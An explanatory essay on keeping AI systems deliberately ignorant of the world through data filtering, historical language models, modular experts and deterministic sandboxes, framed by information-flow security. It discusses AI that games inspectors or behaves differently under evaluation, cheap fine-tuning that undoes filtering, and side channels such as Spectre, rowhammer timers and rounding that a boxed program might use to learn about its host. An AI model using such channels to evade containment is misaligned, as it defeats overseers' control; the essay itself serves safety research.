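# Using information-flow security to limit what an AI learns about the world

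## What it means to restrict what an AI knows

A knowledge-restricted AI is an AI system that its developers deliberately keep ignorant of some part of the real world. That part can be large or small. A program that learns chess by playing against itself gets no information about people or countries. A language model whose developers removed virology from its training text still knows a lot about the world but, if the removal worked, little about viruses. Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies where information travels inside a system and what an observer can infer from the parts they can see. People usually use it to keep data such as medical records and passwords from outsiders, but the same definitions and proofs apply when the observer is an AI and the information to hide is the state of the world.

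Such a system is hard to keep ignorant once people use it, because an operator with a real problem has to describe the problem, and the description contains facts about where the problem came from. The challenge is to provably limit what the AI learns from these descriptions and still get useful work out of it.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant AI

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for keeping AI ignorant of people, using the example of an imagined AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible. If the AI has a model of what humans approve of, it may have used some of its skill to make the designs look good to the inspectors, who have only their own approval to judge by. If it knows about transit but nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good is better evidence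 that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the first case to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the subject. They add that an AI with a good psychological model of humans would find it much easier to hide its activities, break into secured systems or manipulate people. An AI that is ignorant of people can still produce a design that is bad in a way nobody thought to check, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not offer their arguments as decisive.

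With biology, the worry is that users will misuse what the model knows. A model that never learned the biology behind dangerous pathogens is less help to someone who wants to make one. This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

Developers may also want an AI to know little about its own circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines situational awareness as a model's ability to access and use information about itself or the setting it runs in, and warns that a model with this ability can behave differently under evaluation than in use. It is hard to hide from a model whether it is being evaluated. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished evaluations from real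 use significantly better than chance, even without explicit markers.

### The forms it takes

Self-play is the purest form of this restriction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from random moves and knew only the rules. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The drawback of knowing so little is that a network that has learned chess this way cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

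Formal mathematics is a richer subject that reveals almost as little about the world. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that begins with three axioms of propositional logic and one rule of inference (from X and "X implies Y", conclude Y). It has no library of proofs and has read no human text. Whenever its search reaches a theorem, even one it was not looking for, it trains on the steps that led there, and it keeps the most useful theorems as building blocks for later proofs. It found tens of thousands of theorems this way and proved some human-written benchmark problems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier agent that started with only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory and posed its own conjectures. Propositional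 logic is a small part of mathematics, and Ota and colleagues acknowledge that methods which draw on human mathematical writing work very well.

A third option is to train the AI in a simulated world. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal in every puzzle is to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. They then tested their agents on hand-designed puzzles the agents had never trained on. The agents solved most of the puzzles in the smallest of three size classes at the first attempt, but progress in the largest was slow and uneven.

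More ambitious proposals call for a whole invented world with its own history and books. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours*, an undated online post, suggests using today's models to write one, training a new model on that alone, and then supplying real facts "on a need-to-know basis" with each task. Training on fiction does not keep a model ignorant of the real world if it has already learned about it. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) also trains agents in fictional worlds, but the agents are versions of existing language models such as Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on text about the real world.

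Finally, developers can train on ordinary text but leave out everything written after a certain date, which produces a historical language model, or everything on a certain subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The strongest filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did poorly on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss on other subjects.

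Nobody can build a simulated world that reveals nothing about the real one, because its builders have to choose its physics, landscape and language, and each choice reflects the world they live in. An agent trained on the puzzles of *Kinetix*, for example, learns how solid bodies collide and swing on hinges, and most of that is true in the real world too. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a proposal for testing AIs inside simulations, therefore asks for too much when it calls for a virtual world that "contains no information on the real world". The workable aim is to filter the information. A simulated world set in an early historical period can have trade, quarrels and libraries, as long as it contains nothing modern or otherwise out of place.

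The same goes for abstract subjects. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, another online post, discusses "STEM AI", a proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger to train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. A commenter on the post objects that the format and range of the problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about puzzles, which they say reveal something about the people who set them.

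### Limiting what goes in

Most discussion of containing a powerful AI is about limiting its outputs. Developers might let it answer questions, for example, but give it no means of acting directly. Input boxing instead limits the information the AI can get, which addresses different dangers. An AI that can only produce text may still persuade its reader to do something, but it will do so less well if it knows nothing about readers.

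An AI knows what it started with, what it has learned since, and what it can deduce from both. A cautious designer assumes that the AI will deduce everything it can. The designer can then limit what the AI knows only by controlling the information it is given, which is the purpose of information-flow security.

Information-flow security aims to keep secrets from observers who are not cleared to learn them, such as a patient's diagnosis from a visitor in a hospital corridor. Each piece of information gets a security label, which in the simplest scheme is either "high" (secret) or "low" (open to all), and each person or program gets a matching clearance. Information may flow from low to high but not from high to low. A doctor can read the canteen menu, for example, but the menu must not depend on patients' diagnoses, because visitors can read it too.

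That last condition distinguishes flow control from the more familiar access control, which only decides who may open a file. Suppose the kitchen staff, who have permission to see dietary needs, post a notice in the corridor saying that ward 6 now gets gluten-free meals. If ward 6 holds a single patient, any visitor can guess the diagnosis. This doesn't violate access control, because the staff were allowed to see the data and no visitor opened a file. Under flow control, the notice is high because it depends on high information, so it should not be posted where visitors can read it.

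### The AI as the observer

When people apply these ideas to AI, they usually want to protect data the AI holds, for example by stopping an assistant program from leaking someone's emails to strangers. With a knowledge-restricted AI, the AI is instead the low-clearance observer, and the secret is the world state, meaning the facts its developers want to keep from it. The AI's view is everything it can observe: queries, task descriptions, feedback, files, and timing. The operator has high clearance because they live in the world.

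A query therefore travels from high to low, the direction the basic rule forbids. Without exceptions, the rule would block any query whose wording depends on the hidden facts, which includes most queries worth sending. The AI's answers travel from low to high, so the rule allows them. Protecting people from harmful or manipulative answers requires separate limits on outputs. Security engineers would classify this as a matter of integrity (keeping untrusted material from corrupting trusted decisions).

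The state of the world is also an unusual secret, because nobody can write it out, whereas a hospital can point to the database it wants to protect. Most of it is common knowledge to everyone except the AI, so a careless operator may give away a fact without ever having thought of it as a fact. But the developers of a knowledge-restricted AI have an advantage over a hospital, which can't control what its visitors already know, because they chose what the AI was taught.

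### The routes in

Training data is the first and widest route by which an AI learns about the world. A filter misses things, and related material can provide some of the information it removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. The widest filter removed every viral protein and the non-viral proteins that closely resemble one, presumably because a close relative gives much of the same information. Training on an invented world has a similar problem. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* acknowledges that statistical traces of human writing might survive in the invented text, and that the scheme would fail if a model reconstructed the real world from them.

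Further training can also restore what filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the protein families they had removed, and the models regained the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most about $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the removed kind of text, more than earlier safeguards had, but Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing that safeguard would also cost under $100. These results are strong evidence against relying on filtering to protect models that anyone can download. They matter less when one operator keeps the only copy and does not train it further, although someone who stole the weights could.

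An AI can also learn about the world from the machine it runs on. A clock, a network connection or a source of random numbers can each let in outside information, and even the way a processor rounds its arithmetic can give a clue to the type of processor. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that developers can close this route almost completely, and cheaply, by making the whole computation deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same results.

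It is harder to stop an AI from learning through queries and task descriptions, because handling them is its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when someone put it in the prompt. How much the prompt must include depends on the task. Another commenter on the boxing post says that theoretical mathematics requires telling the AI nothing about the world, curing cancer requires a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology, and winning an election requires an account of human society.

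Feedback is an easily overlooked way for an AI to learn about people. An AI that sees which of its answers an operator accepts or rejects learns something about the operator's situation and tastes. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a slower version, in which the verdict never reaches the AI directly. Engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds the process drifts towards designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI with its own model of humans. Oversight in general has the same problem, since people who supervise an AI closely and correct it often are teaching it about themselves.

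### Bits, and twelve depots

The information that comes in by these routes can be measured in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the observer thought both answers equally likely. Suppose an AI knows that its operator works in one of eight cities and considers each equally likely. Learning whether the city is among a given four leaves four possibilities, a second answer that halves the list leaves two, and a third identifies the city. Learning the city therefore gives the AI three bits of information, which is the base-2 logarithm of 8.

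The amount of information in an answer depends on what the observer expected. An answer that the observer gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the AI was already seven-eighths sure of the right city, confirmation gives it only about 0.19 bits. If it was seven-eighths sure of a wrong city, learning that it was mistaken gives it 3 bits.

Suppose an air-freight firm wants the shortest round trip through its 12 depots, a task small enough to examine completely. The operator numbers the depots from 1 to 12 and gives the AI the distance between each of the 66 pairs, but no names, coordinates or map. Each distance is a great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, in whole kilometres and below 4,096. The AI sends back an order in which to visit the depots.

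In this depot example, the world state includes where the depots are, which countries they are in and what surrounds them. The view is the request, the 66 distances and any incidental information, such as the time of arrival. The operator has already removed everything the task doesn't need. The distances have to stay because the task requires them, even though they are measurements of the real Earth.

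## Recording what the AI knows before the first query

Information-flow rules limit only what an AI learns after they take effect, not what it has already learned in training. Suppose a rule ensures that no query gives the AI any information about which city its operator works in. If the operator's address was in the training data, the AI may know the city anyway, even though nobody has broken the rule.

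Any guarantee about queries therefore covers only what they add to the AI's knowledge, so the developer needs a record of what the AI knew beforehand. The record should cover the AI's prior (the probabilities it assigns to different states of the world before it sees a query) and its background knowledge (the facts that let it draw further conclusions from a query). The 66 distances in the depot example reveal far more to an AI that has memorised the coordinates of the world's airports than to one that has never seen a map.

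For some systems the record is short. The theorem-finding agent of Ota and colleagues started with three axioms and a rule of inference. A language model is trained on billions of words that nobody has read in full, so its developers have to test the finished model, or control its training data and infer from that what it has learned. Testing can show that a model has learned something, but it can't prove that the model hasn't, because the testers may not have asked the question that would have revealed it.

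### Models that stop at a year

Historical language models provide the best measurements so far, because an event's date determines whether the model should be able to answer questions about it. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They removed every event whose description contained a year, questioned a modern model (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) about the rest, and kept the 1,744 events for which it answered correctly.

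They then asked each historical model whether it knew of the event, what the event was and when it happened, and Gemini graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year. Correct answers count as recall for events before the cutoff and as leakage for later events.

Luo and colleagues gave the same test to other historical models, including Talkie-1930 and TimeCapsuleLLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. TimeCapsuleLLM is smaller and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. In the table, "tuned" versions were trained further to answer questions.

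| Model | Cutoff | Recall, strict | Recall, relaxed | Leakage, strict | Leakage, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, untuned | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned (larger example set) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

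The leakage rates are very low, but a model that recalls little of its training data would also have a low rate. Talkie-1930's rate was 0.9 percent, or 9 of 1,025 later events. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also gave no fully correct answers about its own period. The tuned TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of earlier events by the relaxed standard. If its training data had covered a later event as much as a typical earlier one, the test would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting that.

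Dividing leakage by recall gives a crude corrected rate of about 3 percent for the tuned TypewriterLM and 1.7 percent for the tuned Talkie-1930. The counts are too small to rank the two models, but a raw leakage rate can understate the problem in a model with poor recall. The test also misses some knowledge of later events. Talkie-1930 leaked no later event by the strict standard, yet Levine and colleagues report that it knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

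Luo and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts a written description of an event, counting its surprise in bits as in the example of the eight cities. The untuned TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter) for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat over the centuries. The rise is good evidence that TypewriterLM was trained on little text about the later period, but because these figures are averages, a few leaked documents would barely change them.

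In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) ran a similar test on a classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840. The model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Liu had already found material from after 1840 by searching the training texts, but none of the tests on the model revealed it.

### How later text gets in

Wrong dates are one cause of leaks. Nearly all of TypewriterLM's text came from Harvard's library, whose catalogue gives each item a main date. For a book this is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it can be the year the series began. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced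 this leak to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

Scanned books also carry text added by libraries, such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues removed this text with fixed rules. TimeCapsuleLLM still produces phrases such as "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues also list modern introductions and footnotes as sources of modern text, and warn that transcription software built on modern AI models sometimes inserts modern facts into the old page it is transcribing.

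The open collections of old Chinese books give no publication dates. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting model's training data was supposed to end at 1840, but when given the list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use that year, the model produced the first character of the next reign name.

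Liu then redated the books with the help of a modern language model, deleted passages containing telltale names and terms, and counted those terms again. Most of the counts had fallen to zero, but Liu points out that this only confirms that the deletion rules ran. A search for signs of later writing that the rules did not use found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

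Kocur (2026) had better dates to work with in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which uses a Polish corpus that ends in 1918, but still could not rely on them. The date field in the catalogue flagged none of 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. Searching the text for later years also produces false alarms, because a 1908 document may mention a loan that runs until 1968, and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia. After training, Kocur went through the records of one source library and identified 90 later translations, which make up 0.04 percent of the corpus. Counting every doubtful case from that library raises the figure to 0.38 percent. A developer can work with a list of known exceptions and an estimate of how much of the corpus they make up, although these do not show that the models are free of later knowledge. Kocur acknowledges that later text without modern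 words or dates would pass the checks.

### Teaching an old model to converse

After its main training, a model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on example conversations, which is called instruction tuning. Present-day people or AI models usually write these examples, so the model can learn modern facts from them as well as a modern way of conversing.

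Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Talkie-1930's answers and trained Talkie-1930 on those verdicts. Finally, they trained it on its conversations with another modern model. After the judging stage, a smaller version talked in listicles. Tuning also raised Talkie-1930's relaxed leakage from 0.3 to 0.9 percent and its recall from 8.8 to 53.3 percent. The test cannot show whether the model learned new facts or became better at stating facts it had already absorbed.

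Developers can screen the example conversations used in instruction tuning for knowledge from after the model's cutoff. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had GPT-4.1 check their example conversations for knowledge from after 1999 and kept only the more than 425,000 that it passed with full confidence. Their formal condition for no leakage is that a text used to test the model must be no more likely than any other to have been in the training data. They derive this condition from the documents' dates and the conversations' labels. The derivation holds if those are right, but they acknowledge that some dates may be wrong and that the screening is imperfect. In their main check, none of the models correctly named a US president elected after its cutoff.

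Luo and colleagues use a stricter rule called lexical grounding. Each answer in the training examples must come from a passage in a pre-1913 document. A program rejects the answer unless every word in it derives from that passage or is on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. For example, an answer based on an 1880 account of the wool trade cannot mention nylon. This check doesn't require deciding what counts as modern.

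Lexical grounding reduces the inflow of modern knowledge but doesn't stop it. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. A version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions for the larger set of 287,860 examples, but a modern model still selected which pairs to keep. Each decision to keep or discard a pair conveys at most one bit, but over so many examples the modern model's preferences could still have an effect. Old words can also, in principle, express a new idea.

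Telling a modern model to answer as if the year were 1913 would be much cheaper, but the model would still have its later knowledge and could use it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that earlier work found such instructions effective when a question asks directly about the fact to be forgotten, but much less effective when the fact is only causally related to the question.

### Leaving out a subject

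Developers who filter a subject out of training data have to decide where it ends, because a subject has no cutoff date. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dual-use biology, they chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter also removed about 9 percent of the documents in a shorter final phase of training. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the documents that the blocklist had flagged in that phase and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

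Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless document can contain a few sentences on the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short passages quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in context. In one version of the method, the model still saw these tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

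Rathi and Radford measured the effect by comparing how much computing filtered and unfiltered models would need to predict medical text equally well. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth as much as a model trained on filtered documents, and less than one seven-thousandth as much as a model trained with the medical tokens replaced. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering only slightly reduced their performance in biology.

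These results are strong, but they are measurements rather than guarantees. The classifier had an 11 percent error rate, measured against noisy labels, so some medical text got through. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

They also found that filtered models keep some trace of what was filtered out. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity could separate medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, perhaps because it was separating unfamiliar material from familiar. This could matter for a knowledge-restricted AI because the location of the gaps in its knowledge is a clue to what its developers wanted to hide.

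Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using the missing knowledge when a prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, helped prevent this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt. Filtering therefore limits only what the model's weights contain, and a single careless query can supply the missing knowledge for as long as the text stays in the model's context.

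### Switching off a module

Ordinary training mixes the influence of every document into one set of weights, and nobody can cleanly remove one document's influence afterwards. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, proposed keeping the influences separate from the start. They had in mind a company whose engineers may each see only some of its code but all want help from a model trained on it.

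The method divides the training data into domains and trains a separate small module, called an expert, on each. When a request arrives, a component called the gate selects the most relevant experts from the permitted domains, and the system combines only these to produce an answer.

The requirement can be stated exactly. Let *D* be the training data, *a* the set of permitted domains, and *M<sub>D</sub>*(*a*, *x*) the probabilities that a model trained on *D* gives to each possible answer to a request *x*. Then for every request *x*,

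*M<sub>D</sub>*(*a*, *x*) = *M<sub>D′</sub>*(*a*, *x*) whenever *D* and *D′* contain the same data in every domain in *a*.

This applies noninterference to training data. Noninterference is the property that changing hidden information changes nothing the observer can see. Here, if a developer replaced the training data in the forbidden domains with anything else, the probability of every answer would stay exactly the same.

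The proof traces how data from a forbidden domain could affect the output. That data influences only the domain's own expert, which is off. The gate and the combining step could also leak information, because in many models built from experts they learn from all the data. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed versions that use only information from the permitted domains, so the leakage is zero. They contrast this with differential privacy, which uses randomness to limit how much any one record can affect the output and so allows a small, controlled leak. With the experts running in parallel, answers took at most 1.9 percent longer, and the models predicted text and code 38 to 62 percent better, by a standard measure, than a model trained only on public data.

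The guarantee does not cover the shared foundation. Tiwari and colleagues added their experts to GPT-2 and OPT, existing language models that had already learned from public text. That works for a company guarding its own code, but a developer who wants an AI ignorant of geography would need a foundation that had never learned any. The proof also takes the division into domains as given. If a cookbook mentions that Marseille is a port, that fact goes to the cookery expert, and removing the geography expert does not remove it. The method therefore guarantees how data is handled once it has been labelled, but the labels can still be wrong in the same ways as in filtering.

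Later systems apply the idea at larger scale or relax it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) lets the owners of a dataset withdraw it by removing the expert trained on it. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that controls which parameters each kind of data can change. A single training run produces a model that can be configured with several sets of abilities, each close to the abilities of a model trained on filtered data. These comparisons are useful evidence, but a noninterference proof also has to rule out every other path from the withdrawn data to the answers.

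Some designs give up the strict boundary for convenience or quality. In *EMO* (2026), the system picks a pool of experts for each document, and the experts' specialities emerge during training instead of being assigned. This avoids labelling, but it leaves no fixed domain for a proof to refer to. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that instruction tuning with separate experts required changes to their shared layers, which earlier work had frozen. If data from a forbidden domain shaped those layers, switching off that domain's expert would not remove the data's influence.

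Developers can also move knowledge into removable experts after ordinary training, but the separation is then much weaker. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried this with hazardous knowledge. In one setting, removing the experts lowered the model's score from 81.8 to 62.9 percent on a four-choice test of dual-use biology, and from 80.4 to 78.6 percent on a general test. Guessing would give 25 percent on the biology test, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

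## Requiring that the AI's view not depend on the world

Tiwari and colleagues proved that nothing in a forbidden domain's training data could change their model's answers. A developer can ask for the same kind of guarantee about what an AI receives after training, so that no hidden fact about the world affects what the AI sees.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined this property, called noninterference, for computers with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For example, suppose a visitor must learn nothing about what the staff do with a file that did not exist at the start. The system must then always report to the visitor that the file does not exist, even after the staff have created it.

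The formal definition compares two histories. Let *h* be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let *P<sub>G</sub>*(*h*) be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. If *out<sub>u</sub>*(*h*) is what user *u* sees after *h*, then *G* does not interfere with *u* when

*out<sub>u</sub>*(*h*) = *out<sub>u</sub>*(*P<sub>G</sub>*(*h*)) for every *h*.

Checking every history would take forever, but Rushby (1992) proves in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that checking single steps is enough. Two states of the machine are equivalent if the observer cannot tell them apart. The system is secure if equivalent states always give the observer the same output, the same command always takes equivalent states to equivalent states, and a command from the forbidden group always leaves the machine in a state equivalent to the one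 before.

A hidden fact gives no commands, so a later version of the definition suits it better. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, compares two runs of a program that start with the same public data and different secrets, and requires the public results to match. For a knowledge-restricted AI, let *p*(*w*) be the permitted part of a world state *w*, meaning the facts the AI may learn, and let *V*(*w*) be the AI's view when the world is in that state. Noninterference then requires, for any two world states *w* and *w′*,

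*V*(*w*) = *V*(*w′*) whenever *p*(*w*) = *p*(*w′*).

The AI's view must be the same in any two world states that agree on everything it is permitted to learn. If it is permitted to learn nothing, its view must be the same in every possible world. When the AI's outputs affect what it sees next, the comparison is between runs in which it sends the same outputs.

To check this condition, a tester has to compare at least two runs that differ only in the hidden fact, because the condition concerns what the operator would have sent if the world had been different. The condition also depends on a complete list of what the AI can observe. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that a system protects a secret only relative to a model of what an observer can see. They note that such a model may leave out things such as running time, power use and the exhaustion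 of shared memory.

### Two ways for a program to break it

Suppose a program prepares the depot request by filling in two fields that the AI will see, a title and a unit of distance. The city and country of the firm's head office are hidden facts.

```
title = city
units = "km"
if country == "United States": units = "miles"
```

The first line copies a hidden fact directly into the AI's view, which is an explicit flow. If the head office were in Bergen instead of Oslo, only the title would change.

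The third line never copies the country, but the value the AI sees depends on the country. This is an implicit flow, or a flow through a branch. Comparing Naples in Italy with Naples in Florida isolates it, because the title is the same in both worlds but the units differ. The AI learns something even when the branch does nothing, because it can infer from "km" that the office is not in the United States. A monitor that only tracked copies of hidden data would miss this.

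Smith describes rules that reject both lines before the program runs. A program may not store a secret value in a public variable, and it may not change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Any program that follows these rules satisfies noninterference if it finishes, and researchers have proved related theorems for programs that call language models. The guarantee requires the program to finish because a program that gets stuck only when a secret has a certain value reveals the secret by not finishing. A developer therefore has to count a missing query as part of the AI's view.

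### When chance is involved

Many systems behave slightly differently each time they run, so two views may differ even when the world is the same. A weaker condition would require only that the hidden facts not change which views are possible. Smith uses an example from the computer scientist John McLean to show why this isn't enough. One part of a program copies a secret number between 1 and 100 into a public variable, and another part writes a random number from the same range to that variable. A coin toss decides which part runs first, and the second overwrites what the first wrote.

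Any number from 1 to 100 can appear, whatever the secret is, so the weaker condition holds. But the secret appears with probability 101/200, and each other number with probability 1/200. An observer who thought all 100 numbers equally likely can now guess the secret correctly slightly more than half the time.

The probabilistic form of noninterference rules this out by requiring every view to have the same probability in both worlds:

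P(*V* = *v* | *w*) = P(*V* = *v* | *w′*) for every view *v*, whenever *p*(*w*) = *p*(*w′*).

The same requirement can be stated using mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing the view reduces the AI's uncertainty about the world. If the AI may learn nothing, the mutual information between the world state *W* and the view *V* must be zero, written *I*(*W*; *V*) = 0. If it may learn only the permitted facts *p*(*W*), the mutual information must be zero once those facts are known, written *I*(*W*; *V* | *p*(*W*)) = 0.

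*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) treats zero leakage and noninterference as equivalent for programs that use no randomness and always finish. The equivalence holds only if every world state has a nonzero probability. If an AI were completely certain of a falsehood, it would count as learning nothing on average from a query that contradicted that belief, because the average ignores worlds to which the AI gave zero probability.

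*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that the probabilistic form of noninterference fails exactly when the hidden input has a causal effect on what the observer sees. Noninterference therefore prevents hidden inputs from affecting what the AI sees, but the AI can still deduce hidden facts from what it is allowed to know. For example, an AI that may know that a firm owns snowploughs can work out that the firm operates somewhere cold without violating the condition. Goguen and Meseguer expressly left out this kind of inference from authorised information.

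### Applying it to the machine

Noninterference is easiest to achieve on the computer that runs the AI. *Side-channels*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that developers can prevent an AI from learning any particular facts about a subject such as virology or human psychology if they meet two conditions.

The first condition is that the training data should be just as likely in an alternative universe where intelligent octopuses with a different chemistry had built the AI. Games of Go played by the AI against itself would meet this condition, and so would a simulation of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws. The condition is close to the probabilistic form of noninterference, with the octopuses' universe as one of the world states. The second condition requires a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running a program) with error-correcting memory and no clock, network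 connection, source of randomness or anything else that could make results vary.

The argument for the sandbox starts from how much less a program can observe from inside a computer than someone can from outside. Someone outside who wants the computer's secrets can time its operations, listen to it with a microphone or measure its magnetic field. A program inside has only its inputs and the results of its own calculations. If it computes a deterministic function, and the machine does so correctly, the result is the same in any building, country or universe, so it can't contain information about which one the machine is in. The most the program could learn is that whoever is running it has enough computing power to run it, and according to the post, even that is doubtful.

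Rushby's step-by-step method gives the same conclusion. Two machines that start in the same state and receive the same inputs are in the same state after the first step, and therefore after every later step. Commenters on the post accepted this logic but questioned whether real hardware meets its assumptions.

One objection is that rounding reveals details of the hardware. Computers round most of their arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A commenter gives the example of a processor whose eight cores each add up an eighth of a list, which leaves a trace of that arrangement in the total. The post's author replies that binary arithmetic is a natural choice that alien engineers would probably make too, and that developers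 should filter out the few details that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answers that every design decision, such as how many digits to keep, reveals a few more bits of information.

Both are partly right. If developers specify every rounding rule and the order of every addition, any machine that follows the specification gives the same result, so the AI learns only that the machine follows it. But people in this world wrote the specification, so it contains some information about them, just as the design of a simulated world does. That information belongs in the record of what the AI knew before its first query. Developers also have to control what else the machine is processing. Some servers handle several users' requests in one batch and scale the numbers to suit the whole batch, so one user's data can slightly alter another's results.

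A more serious objection concerns timing. In Spectre attacks, a sandboxed program measures tiny delays in the processor to work out data it has no permission to read. The author replies that these attacks need a clock or something that can serve as one, and the sandbox has neither. A commenter suggests that a program might build a crude timer using rowhammer, an effect in which writing rapidly to the same part of memory can flip nearby bits. The number of writes needed to flip a bit could indicate how much time has passed. The commenter doesn't claim that this would work, only that nobody has ruled out every method like it.

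Large AI systems also run on thousands of processors at once, and small differences in speed can change the order in which results arrive. The author proposes making processors wait for each other, which leaves some idle at times. Developers of blockchain contracts, which must give identical results on every participant's computer, have already made some software environments fully deterministic. Doing the same for AI processors takes more work, but the author expects that a laboratory that cares about determinism could achieve it without a noticeable loss of speed.

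### Faults in memory

Even a perfectly specified machine sometimes makes mistakes. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in memory, and a flipped bit is an input that nobody chose. Goguen and Meseguer left fault tolerance out of their theory too.

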